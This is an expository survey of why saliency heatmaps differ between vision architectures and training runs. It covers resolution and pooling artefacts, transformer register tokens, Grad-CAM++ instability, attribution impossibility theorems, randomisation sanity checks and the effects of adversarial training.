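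Heatmap resolution also differs between networks when the method is the same. Each cell in VGG-16's 14 × 14 grid covers a quarter of the area that a ResNet-50 cell does. If both networks respond to a dog's ear and only one cell lights up in each, ResNet-50's blob will be about four times as large, and a reader may conclude that VGG-16 is more focused.

Enlarging a heatmap can also leave visible blocks. Nishankar and colleagues found them in Grad-CAM maps from Swin and from PVT-v2 and MaxViT, two other transformers that end in a 7 × 7 grid. The block edges line up with the grid's 32-pixel cells. The shifted windows in which Swin computes attention are unlikely to be the cause, because PVT-v2 and MaxViT have no shifted windows and show the same blocks or stronger ones.

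Plain vision transformers produce a different pattern, even in pixel-level maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared a ResNet-18, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer after the same fine-tuning. Unlike the usual heatmaps, its maps show how training images influenced a prediction, but they also depend on gradients at the pixels. Only the transformer's maps were visibly tiled with 16 × 16 squares.

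The tiling comes from the transformer's first layer. If $x_p$ is the vector of pixels in patch $p$, the network turns it into a token $t_p=Ex_p$ with the same matrix $E$ for every patch. The gradient at the pixels is therefore

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_p}=E^{\top}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial t_p}$$

Every square is a mixture of the same fixed patterns, the columns of $E^{\top}$, and nothing blends the gradient across the border between two squares. SmoothGrad doesn't help much, because the borders fall in the same place in every noisy copy of the image. *DAVE* (2026) shows such grids in SmoothGrad maps from three versions of the vision transformer. It promotes a rival method, so the examples may be unflattering, but the equation gives good reason to expect the grid.

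### How a network shrinks its feature maps

Convolutional networks can also put patterns into gradients at the points where they reduce the size of their feature maps. For example, a convolution with a stride of two moves its filter two cells at a time. If the filter is three cells wide, every second input cell falls under two filter positions and the cells in between fall under one. If all the filter's weights are 1 and the gradient arriving from the layer above is 1 everywhere, the gradient passed back to the input is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on. These stripes don't come from the image, and in two dimensions they form a regular grid.

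Max-pooling shrinks a feature map by keeping the largest value in each small block. The gradient goes back only to the cell that held that value, and the others get zero. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the cells, so it adds much less graininess to the heatmap.

*Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (Grabska-Barwińska, 2020) compared VGG-16, which applies max-pooling before every reduction in size, with a ResNet-50 that does so only after its first layer and then uses strided convolutions. Grabska-Barwińska made a map at each layer by multiplying activations by their gradients. To isolate the effect of texture, she applied each map to a photograph other than the one it was made from. She removed the pixels that the map ranked lowest and recorded how much of the image she could delete before the predicted class changed. A low figure suggested that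 the map's texture was disrupting the network.

In ResNet-50, the figure dipped at the layers just before each strided reduction, apart from the first layer. VGG-16 had no such dips. She suspected downsampling without pooling created high-frequency artefacts, and recommended max-pooling for networks that people need to interpret.

Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Strikes Back*, instead name max-pooling as a main source of the noise. They used a Fourier transform, which splits an image into waves of different widths, to measure how much of a gradient's strength lies in fine detail. In their ResNet-50, which has max-pooling between its blocks, that share jumped at each pooling step. When they replaced max-pooling with average pooling, the results clearly differed. An untrained ResNet-50 showed a similar rise, so this part of the noise can't reflect anything the network learned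 about images.

The two studies conflict less than their advice suggests. They used different versions of ResNet-50 and measured different things, and Muzellec and colleagues also list striding as a cause. Both studies point to the step at which a network discards cells. Muzellec and colleagues have the stronger causal claim because they swapped the pooling operation itself, whereas Grabska-Barwińska compared two networks that differ in many ways.

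They also tested whether the fine detail matters. A gradient should predict how the output changes after a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image:

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_x f(x)$$

Removing the fine detail from the gradient hardly worsened this prediction, but replacing the gradient with zeros, a shuffled copy or random noise did worsen it. The fine detail therefore seems to contain little useful information, at least for small changes.

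They then filtered the gradients before making heatmaps. On ResNet-50, this raised a faithfulness score, based on deleting and inserting pixels, from 0.18 to 0.28 for the plain gradient and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. They had chosen the amount of filtering that maximised this score on a separate set of images. The best amount differed even between ResNets, so smoothing every network's map equally would favour some networks. The benefit was smaller for a vision transformer, which suggests that its noise has other causes.

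### Rectifiers and irrelevant features

*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2019) lists three earlier explanations for grainy gradients. The scattered pixels may really matter to the network's output, the gradient may jump about because ReLUs and max-pooling make the network piecewise linear, or the output may have levelled off, which leaves important features with small gradients. The paper adds a fourth explanation, that networks don't filter out irrelevant features during the forward pass.

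A ReLU lets the gradient through wherever the neuron was active, whether or not the neuron responded to anything useful:

$$R_i^{(l)}=\mathbb 1\big[a_i^{(l)}>0\big]\,R_i^{(l+1)}$$

Here $a_i^{(l)}$ is the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$, and $R$ is the gradient propagated back toward the input. A background feature that activates neurons in every layer will therefore appear in the heatmap.

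To test this, Kim and colleagues replaced the top-left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values. A network trained on these images had nothing to learn from the patch, and its test accuracy barely changed, but its gradient maps were visibly non-zero there. These maps were correct in a narrow sense, because changing a pixel in the patch would have changed the score slightly. But they would mislead anyone who took brightness as a sign of useful evidence. Kim and colleagues don't claim that irrelevant features explain all the noise.

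Their remedy, RectGrad, passes the gradient through a neuron only if the product of its activation and gradient exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$R_i^{(l)}=\mathbb 1\big[a_i^{(l)}R_i^{(l+1)}>\tau\big]\,R_i^{(l+1)}$$

They set $\tau$ as a percentile of these products in each layer. For photographs of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles gave maps that highlighted the insect and flowers or grass that might help identify it. Above the 95th, the maps highlighted the spots on its wings. All the maps came from the same network, so its apparent focus depended on the threshold chosen for the method.

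Kim and colleagues also observed noise building up as the gradient travelled back through the layers. But depth alone is a poor guide to how noisy a network's heatmaps will be, since *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* found its ResNet-50 slightly less sensitive to noise than its ResNet-18. Training matters too, because networks trained to resist adversarial images tend to have cleaner gradients.

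### Bright spots in the background

Attention maps from vision transformers often have a few very bright spots in empty parts of the image, such as a patch of sky. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) traces these spots to tokens with unusually high norms (vector lengths). These tokens appear mostly in background patches with little information, and the paper concludes that the network reuses them for internal computation.

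The evidence comes partly from simple classifiers given only one token. According to the summary in *Enhancing Transformer-Based Vision Models* (2025), high-norm tokens were worse than ordinary ones for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but better for recognising what the whole image showed. A bright spot in the sky can therefore correctly show that the class token draws on the token at that position, yet still mislead about the photograph, because most of what that token holds has come from elsewhere in the image.

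Darcet and colleagues added a few tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and can do this job instead. The spots disappeared and the attention maps became smoother, while performance stayed about the same or improved slightly. The network without registers may have been using the object all along and storing information about it in a token for a patch of sky, even though someone comparing the two maps would probably say that the network with registers "looks at the object" more.

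*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on a wider range of models and supported only part of this account. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, it confirmed that high-norm tokens were about 2.5 times as likely as ordinary ones to be in low-information areas. But it also found such tokens in small models, whereas the original account had tied them to large ones. In the next-largest DINOv2, some bright spots in the attention map belonged to tokens with ordinary norms, so high norms can't explain every spot.

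Not all vision transformers have this problem. DINO, the vision transformer that preceded DINOv2, has clean maps. Comparing a convolutional network with DINO could therefore give a very different result from comparing it with DINOv2, and neither result would be strong evidence about transformers in general.

The spots can also be removed without retraining. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) found that a sparse set of neurons causes them in several models, including CLIP and DINOv2. The paper describes removing the outliers by editing those neurons' activations, so the original weights can produce either a speckled map or a clean one.

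### Grad-CAM on newer transformers

Grad-CAM assumes that the final feature maps still show where things are, and some newer transformers strain that assumption. In ordinary attention, each location computes its own softmax weights over all the tokens. Linear attention saves time by replacing the softmax with a simpler function $\phi$ and reordering the multiplication:

$$\phi(Q)\big(\phi(K)^{\top}V\big)$$

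The part in brackets is a single summary of the whole image, which every location shares. That could easily make the locations more alike.

Nishankar and colleagues measured this in EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. They calculated the strength of the final features at each location, then divided the standard deviation across the grid by the mean. The result was 0.29 for EfficientViT and 0.56 for Swin, although both end in a 7 × 7 grid. Grad-CAM on EfficientViT often peaked in the corners or background, while SmoothGrad maps of the same networks peaked on the object much more often.

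Flat features are a plausible cause. Suppose all 49 values in a Grad-CAM map lie between 0.95 and 1.05. When software rescales them to run from 0 to 1, a cell only a few per cent higher than the others looks like a strong hot spot. However, the measurement covers only 20 images, and EfficientViT differs from Swin in more than its attention. A better test would change the attention in one network and keep everything else the same.

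Grad-CAM++ has a separate weakness. Ordinary Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, which tends to cancel its swings. Grad-CAM++ gives each location $(i,j)$ its own weight:

$$\alpha_{ij}^{kc}=\frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^2}+\sum_{a,b}A_{ab}^k\,\dfrac{\partial^3 S_c}{(\partial A_{ij}^k)^3}}$$

The two terms in the denominator can nearly cancel. If the second derivative is 0.10 and the sum is −0.19, the denominator is 0.01 and the weight is 10. If the sum changes to −0.21, the weight becomes −10. A tiny change in the image can therefore reverse a location's contribution.

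Nishankar and colleagues argue that this happens under global attention, where every token affects the class score through the same softmax and the sum includes many terms of different signs. They added slight noise to 100 images and measured how much the maps changed. On the plain vision transformer, the median change was 0.24 for Grad-CAM and 2.03 for Grad-CAM++, which reached 523 on its worst image. On Swin, where attention stays within windows, the median was 0.18 for both methods. On MaxViT, which mixes tokens across the whole image, Grad-CAM++ failed to produce a usable map for 78 of the 100 images.

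This pattern fits the explanation well, though it is indirect evidence about the denominator. In the same exercise, plain Grad-CAM on the same vision transformer had an average instability of 1.94 with one software implementation and 0.27 with another, a gap that could easily be mistaken for a difference between architectures.

### When no single method fits both networks

Like attention rollout, some other methods work only on certain networks. The published rules for AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, cover standard softmax attention but not windowed or linear attention. Nishankar and colleagues also tried the relevance propagation in Captum, a widely used software library, but it did not run on any of their eight networks.

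When an architecture lacks the part that a heatmap's definition relies on, people can broaden the definition, but the same name then covers two different quantities. For ordinary vision transformers, Baxevanakis and colleagues drew attention maps from the class token's weights. Swin has no class token, so they averaged the attention that each location received from all the others. Only the first kind of map shows what feeds the classification directly.

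State-space models need methods of their own. These are recurrent networks, so they have no attention matrix. Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, studied VideoMamba, which applies the idea to video. In simplified form, its state follows

$$h_s=a_s h_{s-1}+b_s u_s$$

where $u_s$ is the input at step $s$ and $a_s$ sets how much of the old state survives. An input's contribution to the final state is $b_s u_s$ multiplied by every later $a$. If each $a$ were 0.9, an input 50 steps from the end would keep about 0.5% of its original weight.

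VideoMamba processes the tokens backwards in one of its two passes, so the first frame comes just before the position where the classifier takes its input. Trędowicz and colleagues found that this affects heatmaps. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, ranked the first frame highest in 86.7% of 300 clips, compared with about 6% expected by chance. The figure was 67.0% for MambaLRP, a form of relevance propagation for these models, and 28.0% for their own method, READ.

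Some of this preference could be real, since a fading memory favours recent inputs. On a small VideoMamba tested on the same dataset, researchers checked how READ and MambaLRP ranked frames by inserting and removing them, and the two methods scored almost equally, at 0.144 and 0.139. But researchers who used one of these methods on VideoMamba and another on a transformer could easily mistake a property of the method for a property of the model.

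| Method | ResNet-50 | Plain vision transformer | Swin | VideoMamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients, Integrated Gradients, occlusion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes, from an earlier point in the network | Yes | Layer-CAM, a relative |
| Attention rollout | No | Yes | No | No |
| AttnLRP | No | Yes | No published rules | No |
| MambaLRP, READ | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the methods in the first row apply in the same form to all four.

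### Rendering

The last step, turning scores into colours, can also create a difference. Many papers use min-max scaling, which subtracts the smallest value $v_{\min}$ and divides by the range:

$$v'=\frac{v-v_{\min}}{v_{\max}-v_{\min}}$$

Suppose a map has a value of 10 on the object, 1 on the background, and 100 at one stray background pixel. After min-max scaling, the object has a value of $(10-1)/(100-1)\approx 0.09$ and looks almost black, while the stray pixel is fully bright. If the researcher clips every value above 10 to 10 before scaling, the object rises to 1. The stray pixel is also at 1, but a single pixel is easy to overlook.

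A vision transformer's bright background tokens can leave the other patches with values too low to see clearly, as Baxevanakis and colleagues note. Two networks might have identical scores on the object, but a single extreme token could make the object look unimportant in one of the heatmaps. Clipping has a drawback too, because it hides the outlier from readers who might want to know about it.

The choice of interpolation also matters. When Grabska-Barwińska replaced bilinear enlargement with a method she calls linear, her maps' advantage over maps from unrelated photographs fell by half. All of her maps then did worse than the plain gradient, although several had previously done better.

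Signs can mislead in a similar way. Many heatmaps use red for evidence in favour of a class and blue for evidence against it. In a ResNet-50, Grabska-Barwińska found that large regions turned blue in some layers. She reduced the network's bias terms (constants added inside each layer) to zero while retraining it to match its original outputs. The network recovered over 99% of its performance, and the maps mostly stopped changing sign. So a region can switch from blue to red even when the network classifies images almost exactly as before. Maps of absolute values, which discard the sign, changed much less.

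### Measuring concentration

A number for focus seems to offer a way past these problems with colour. One common choice is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. For $n$ scores in increasing order, $v_{(1)}\le\dots\le v_{(n)}$, it is

$$G=\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n} i\,v_{(i)}}{n\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_{(i)}}-\frac{n+1}{n}$$

An even map has a coefficient of 0, and a map with all its score in one place comes close to 1.

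However, the coefficient depends on the grid. If one pixel out of 16 is active and the rest are zero, the coefficient is 15/16. Averaging the pixels in four blocks of four leaves one active block out of four, which lowers the coefficient to 3/4. Enlarging the map back to 16 pixels doesn't restore the original value, because the score is now spread evenly over four pixels. A network with a coarser final grid can therefore seem less focused even when it responds to the same spot.

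Nishankar and colleagues warn about the opposite error, in which a coarse method looks more selective than it is. Both errors can happen. Averaging a map over blocks lowers the coefficient or leaves it unchanged. But Grad-CAM does more than blur a gradient, and its ReLU can set whole cells to zero, which raises the coefficient.

Their own scores, which use a Gini-style coefficient, depend heavily on the heatmap method. For ResNet-50 alone, they range from 0.034 with RISE to 0.760 with LIME, which fits a simple linear model to altered copies of the image. With the plain gradient, they range only from 0.435 to 0.640 across all eight networks. Among the Grad-CAM maps, the most concentrated came from the two EfficientViT models, which scored 0.745 and 0.752 and were the networks on which Grad-CAM most often missed the object.

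### What the impossibility theorems exclude

All these mechanisms can make heatmaps differ even when the models rely on the same parts of the input. Models that behave differently can also get matching heatmaps. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can give the same scores to models that respond to their inputs in opposite ways.

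Their main result assumes that the method is complete, meaning its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of models equal the sum of the individual models' scores. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class of functions, and neural networks easily satisfy this.

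Now suppose someone looks at a feature's score and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model, such as whether a small increase in that feature would raise or lower the output. Let sensitivity and specificity be the chances of answering correctly under each hypothesis, in the worst case over the models that fit it. The theorem says that

$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Guessing by coin toss already gives a total of 1. The same limit applies to related tasks, such as checking whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

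An example with one input shows why. Let $f(x)=x$, and let $g$ rise linearly from 0 at $x=0$ to 1.25 at $x=0.75$, then fall linearly through 1 at $x=1$. With a baseline of 0, a complete method must give the input $x=1$ a score of 1 for both functions, because both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. But a small increase from $x=1$ raises $f$ and lowers $g$. Completeness relates the score to the difference in output between the input and a distant baseline, so it doesn't determine how the function behaves near the input.

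The theorem doesn't cover every heatmap. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the plain gradient isn't complete, and SmoothGrad usually isn't either. Grad-CAM discards negative evidence and attention rollout never uses the class score, so neither can be relied on to add up to the output. But a method isn't necessarily good because the theorem doesn't apply to it. The plain gradient, for example, is accurate for tiny changes by definition, but it can be badly wrong about the effect of hiding a whole object.

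In fairness, Integrated Gradients was built for a different question. In the example, a score of 1 correctly measures how much the output rose between the baseline and the input. But this doesn't help someone who wants to know how two networks would respond to a change in the photograph.

Another reply is that the theorem concerns the worst case, while trained networks are far from arbitrary functions. Integrated Gradients may well do better than chance on the networks people use, but this needs testing on the architectures being compared. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating exactly what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly on altered inputs, which can answer the question better than a more elaborate attribution method.

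## Experiments that change only the weights

Retraining a network can change its heatmaps even if the architecture stays the same. Training usually starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two runs of the same program end with different weights, often with nearly the same accuracy. A researcher needs to know how much heatmaps vary between runs before attributing a cleaner or more focused one to the architecture.

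### Retraining the same network

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging*, trained two InceptionV3 networks and one DenseNet121 (both convolutional designs) to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. They compared heatmaps within and across architectures using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated. All five heatmap methods gave considerably different maps for the two InceptionV3 networks. Across the two architectures, Grad-CAM's maps were the most similar, and those from SmoothGrad, alone or combined with Integrated Gradients, were the least similar.

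Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, extended the work to eight methods and a second set of X-rays, some showing a collapsed lung. This time they used the structural similarity index, as the liquid network papers did. On both sets, XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable method, and SmoothGrad was the least.

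| X-rays | Method | Two InceptionV3 networks | InceptionV3 and DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | XRAI | 0.836 | 0.754 |
| Pneumonia | SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.184 |
| Collapsed lung | XRAI | 0.643 | 0.487 |

With SmoothGrad on the pneumonia images, retraining alone lowered the index from a perfect 1 to 0.270, and changing the architecture lowered it by only another 0.086. For XRAI on the same images, about two-thirds of the total drop came with retraining. These shares are rough, because equal drops in the index don't necessarily mean equal losses of similarity, but they suggest that any effect of architecture is small. On the collapsed-lung images, SmoothGrad maps from the two different architectures were more alike than maps from the two InceptionV3 networks.

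The study bases each comparison on only one pair of networks, so it can't show how much the figures would vary with other runs. All the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Training them from scratch might have produced bigger differences.

A 2024 study of glaucoma, *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, used 20 networks, five of each of four convolutional architectures. The researchers reduced each heatmap of a retina to seven numbers, the share of the brightest pixels in each of six sectors around the optic disc and in the background. Although such a coarse measure should be insensitive to small differences, the median correlations between networks of the same architecture were mostly between 0 and 0.25 for VGG19 and InceptionV3, and somewhat higher for ResNet50 and Xception.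 Across architectures, the average was about 0.125. Correlations between trained networks and copies of them with random weights reached about 0.25 at most, so two trained networks often agreed no better than a trained and an untrained one could.

Changing the architecture lowered the agreement further. But the five networks of each architecture had also been trained on different portions of the data, so the figures probably overstate the effect of chance alone. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) changed settings such as the random seed and image order. On another set of chest X-rays, their measure of consistency averaged about 33% for deep networks, against 94% for kernel methods, an older type of classifier.

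Localisation also varies between runs. In *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics*, researchers trained three models five times each, changing only the starting weights. The overlap between the heatmaps' peaks and the regions experts had marked on chest X-rays varied substantially between runs. A comparison using one run per architecture could therefore put either architecture ahead.

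### How much of a map survives retraining

A handful of networks gives a poor estimate of typical variation. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each of three architectures. For each image they calculated the average map $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at every pixel, and then the ratio

$$\mathrm{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert_2}{\lVert\sigma\rVert_2}$$

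Below 1, the scatter between runs is larger than what the runs have in common. These are the results for Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

| Method | VGG19 | ResNet18 | ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.748 | 1.171 | 1.253 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

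ResNet101 has the least repeatable maps of the three with the plain gradient and the most repeatable with Grad-CAM. The ranking of architectures by heatmap stability in this table therefore depends on the method.

Grad-CAM also has an arithmetical advantage because its standard form has no negative values, so averaging the maps cancels nothing. Even maps with random values spread evenly between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of about 1.7. The ResNets' ratios are well above that, but VGG19's isn't. Woerl and colleagues did check four images with the structural similarity index and found a broadly similar ranking of methods.

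Giving every ResNet18 the same starting weights raised the ratio for gradient maps from 0.694 to only 0.830, so randomness later in training matters too. In small networks, wider layers made the maps more repeatable, while extra layers, ReLUs and max-pooling made them less so. Some architectures will therefore look more erratic than others in a single map, even if their average maps are equally clean.

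Averaging over runs raises the ratio in proportion to the square root of the number of networks, so 30 copies should raise ResNet101's gradient ratio from 0.444 to about 2.4. Smoothing each map takes less computation, but *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* gives theoretical and experimental evidence that more smoothing makes maps less faithful to the original gradient, even as it makes them more stable across training runs. Smoothing evidently doesn't guarantee stability, given how badly SmoothGrad did on the X-rays.

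Heatmaps from different training runs can disagree and still be accurate. If a retina shows signs of glaucoma in two places, one network may learn to use the first and another the second. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, studied this possibility with pools of 100 networks, varying the starting weights, the order of the data or the dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training). They compared maps only where two networks predicted the same class, and found that networks with similar performance could still attribute that prediction to different features. Changing the starting weights generally gave the lowest agreement on tables of data, while the source of randomness mattered less on images.

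Apicella and colleagues don't claim that the maps show what causes the predictions. But a difference that comes and goes with the random seed isn't a property of the architecture, whether the seed changes the maps or what the networks actually rely on.

Patterns across many images may be steadier than single heatmaps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) correlates models' rankings of image regions. Its main correlations were highly stable across seeds for ResNet50 and InceptionV3, even though individual heatmaps can vary.

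### Replacing the weights with random numbers

A method can be highly repeatable because its output doesn't depend on the network. An edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness, would produce the same picture for every network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 steps, working from the output back toward the input, and made a new heatmap after each step. If a method depends on what the network has learned, its heatmap should change a great deal.

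The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the layers were randomised. Guided Backpropagation, which lets only positive gradients back through each ReLU, hardly changed, and neither did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Guided Backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had been randomised. The signs of the scores were scrambled almost immediately, but their sizes still followed the bird, so a heatmap of the absolute values would have shown a bird even though the network could no longer recognise one.

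In a companion test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which forced them to memorise the answers. The networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Integrated Gradients heatmaps still showed the shape of the digit or garment.

XRAI, the most repeatable method on chest X-rays, did badly on the randomisation test. Arun and colleagues found that its maps still resembled the originals on both sets of X-rays after they had randomised every layer of the network. On the pneumonia images, SmoothGrad's maps from the randomised network matched the doctors' boxes better than its maps from the trained one.

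### How an untrained network outlines an object

Adebayo and colleagues explain the outlines with a tiny network that has one 3 × 3 filter $w$, a ReLU, and a sum over the whole image. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the filter's response is positive and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+l}\,w_{kl}$$

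In an even patch of sky, the filter responds the same way everywhere, so every $a$ is the same and so is the gradient. Where the sky meets a roof, some responses are positive and others are not, so the gradient changes.

A filter with arbitrary weights can produce a heatmap that marks an edge, as in a row of pixels that changes from a bright part with values of 5 to a dark part with values of 1. At each pixel, the filter adds the pixel itself to twice its right neighbour and subtracts twice its left neighbour. Away from the boundary, the responses are positive and the gradient is $2+1-2=1$ at every pixel. At the two pixels where bright meets dark, the responses are −3 and −7, so the ReLU sets them to zero. This changes the gradient at the four pixels around the boundary to 3, 2, −2 and −1.

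Multiplying by the input has a stronger effect. If a white digit covers 20% of a black image, gradient times input is exactly zero on all the black pixels. 100% of the score then falls on the digit whatever the weights are, so even an untrained network gets a perfect localisation score. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives the same result.

A network with random weights can still extract useful information from an image. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) cites a finding that handwritten digits could be recognized from the features of an untrained convolutional network with only a 2% error rate. In *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024), maps from a fully random ResNet34 did slightly better than random heatmaps on a deletion test, which suggests that the architecture alone contributes something. A convolutional network and a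 transformer could therefore differ in apparent focus before either is trained.

### Objections to the randomisation test

In 2021 Yona and Greenfeld argued that the choice of task can make a method fail this test even if the method is sound. If an image contains only a digit on an empty background, for example, even very different networks may have only the digit to respond to. Using simple tasks of their own, Yona and Greenfeld showed that some of the original conclusions might reflect the choice of task.

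Binder and colleagues objected in 2023 to randomising from the top down. The lower layers keep their trained weights for most of the test, and a channel with large activations will probably still have a large effect on the output after the layers above it are randomised. If one channel has an activation of 10 and another has an activation of 1, and both get new random weights from the same bell curve, the stronger channel will still contribute more about 94% of the time. So a faithful map should keep some of its original shape. They also showed that uninformative noise does well on the test, because it never resembles the original map.

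Hedström and colleagues proposed two revisions in 2024. One averages the maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, to reduce the effect of speckle. The other measures how much more complex a map becomes after full randomisation, instead of comparing maps with each other.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) points to the final multiplication by the input as a more specific cause of failure. Without it, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT did react to random weights. This only partly defends the methods, because Integrated Gradients isn't complete without the multiplication. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) shows that relevance propagation can also leave a bird visible after several blocks are randomised. A modified version removed much of the bird, but this doesn't prove that the new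 map is more faithful to the trained network.

Whether a method passes also depends on how researchers measure similarity. Guided Backpropagation failed in 2018 but passed on both sets of X-rays in 2020, when Arun and colleagues required only that the new map resemble the original less than maps of unrelated images resembled each other. In the glaucoma study, it passed with random weights but failed with random labels. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as a pass, but its scores on the structural similarity index were close to those of the two failing methods.

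The test is therefore weak evidence of which heatmap method is better, but it provides a baseline for comparing architectures. If an untrained transformer already has a more focused map than an untrained convolutional network, training can't explain that part of the difference.

### Training on adversarial images

Training can also make heatmaps cleaner without changing the architecture. In adversarial training, an algorithm slightly alters the training images in ways likely to fool the network, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly.

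*How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) compared standard and adversarially trained (robust) versions of AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. It used nine attribution methods and 2,000 images that both versions of a network had classified correctly. It measured localisation with the pointing game and with the overlap between a box a person drew around the object and a box software drew from the heatmap. The other metrics track the network's confidence as software adds pixels to a blank image (insertion) or removes them from the photograph (deletion), starting with those brightest in the heatmap.

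| Metric | Gradient-based methods | Grad-CAM and CAM | Methods that alter the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | Robust better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Box overlap | Robust better | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Insertion | Standard better | Standard better | Standard better |
| Deletion | Robust better | Robust better | Robust better |

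The localisation results suggest that adversarial training mainly changes the fine detail. Gradient maps improved, but Grad-CAM maps of the two versions of the network looked similar for most images, so both may rely on much the same regions. The cleaner gradient probably reflects a function that really is smoother, since a robust network should react less to tiny changes in pixels.

It is unclear whether the cleaner maps were also more faithful. They scored better on deletion but worse on insertion, which Nourelahi and colleagues attribute to differences in the networks' confidence. The standard ResNet-50 gave the correct class an average probability of 0.89, and the robust one gave it 0.56. The robust network therefore starts lower on the deletion curve, which improves its score even if the heatmap is no better. Across networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation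 of 0.88.

Adversarial training produced cleaner maps but lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs from 76% to 56%, while raising its accuracy on adversarial images from under 1% to 36%. Two versions trained on both kinds of image kept an accuracy of about 77% on ordinary photographs, and their localisation scores fell between those of the standard and robust networks. Someone who compared a robust network of one architecture with a standard network of another could easily mistake an effect of training for an effect of architecture.

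### Are transformer maps more coherent?

In *COSE*, Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023) claim that most methods explain transformers better than convolutional networks, and that the transformers' maps look more coherent. They tested seven methods on two convolutional networks (ResNet50 and the newer ConvNeXt) and two transformers (a plain vision transformer and Swin), using five sets of images.

Their score combines two properties. Consistency measures whether the map stays the same when a change to the image leaves the prediction alone. If someone flips a photograph and the network still predicts "flamingo", the map should flip too, so the software flips it back and compares it with the original using the structural similarity index. Sensitivity measures whether the map changes when the prediction does, and it takes one minus the index. COSE is their harmonic mean:

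$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2\times\text{consistency}\times\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

A blank map is perfectly consistent but has no sensitivity, so it scores zero. To test sensitivity to the weights, Daroya and colleagues used checkpoints from earlier in each network's training. They doubted that anyone could reliably predict how replacing parts of a network by hand should change a heatmap. Checkpoints avoid that problem because they come from real training.

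As a group, the transformers had a higher average COSE score for every method and every set of images. The averages across the five sets look less uniform when the four architectures are separate:

| Method | ResNet50 | ConvNeXt | Swin | Plain vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 58.5% | 63.8% | 66.6% | 68.7% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 42.9% | 63.4% | 55.3% | 58.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 54.3% | 61.4% | 63.4% | 65.6% |
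| SmoothGrad | 53.7% | 56.5% | 59.0% | 61.3% |

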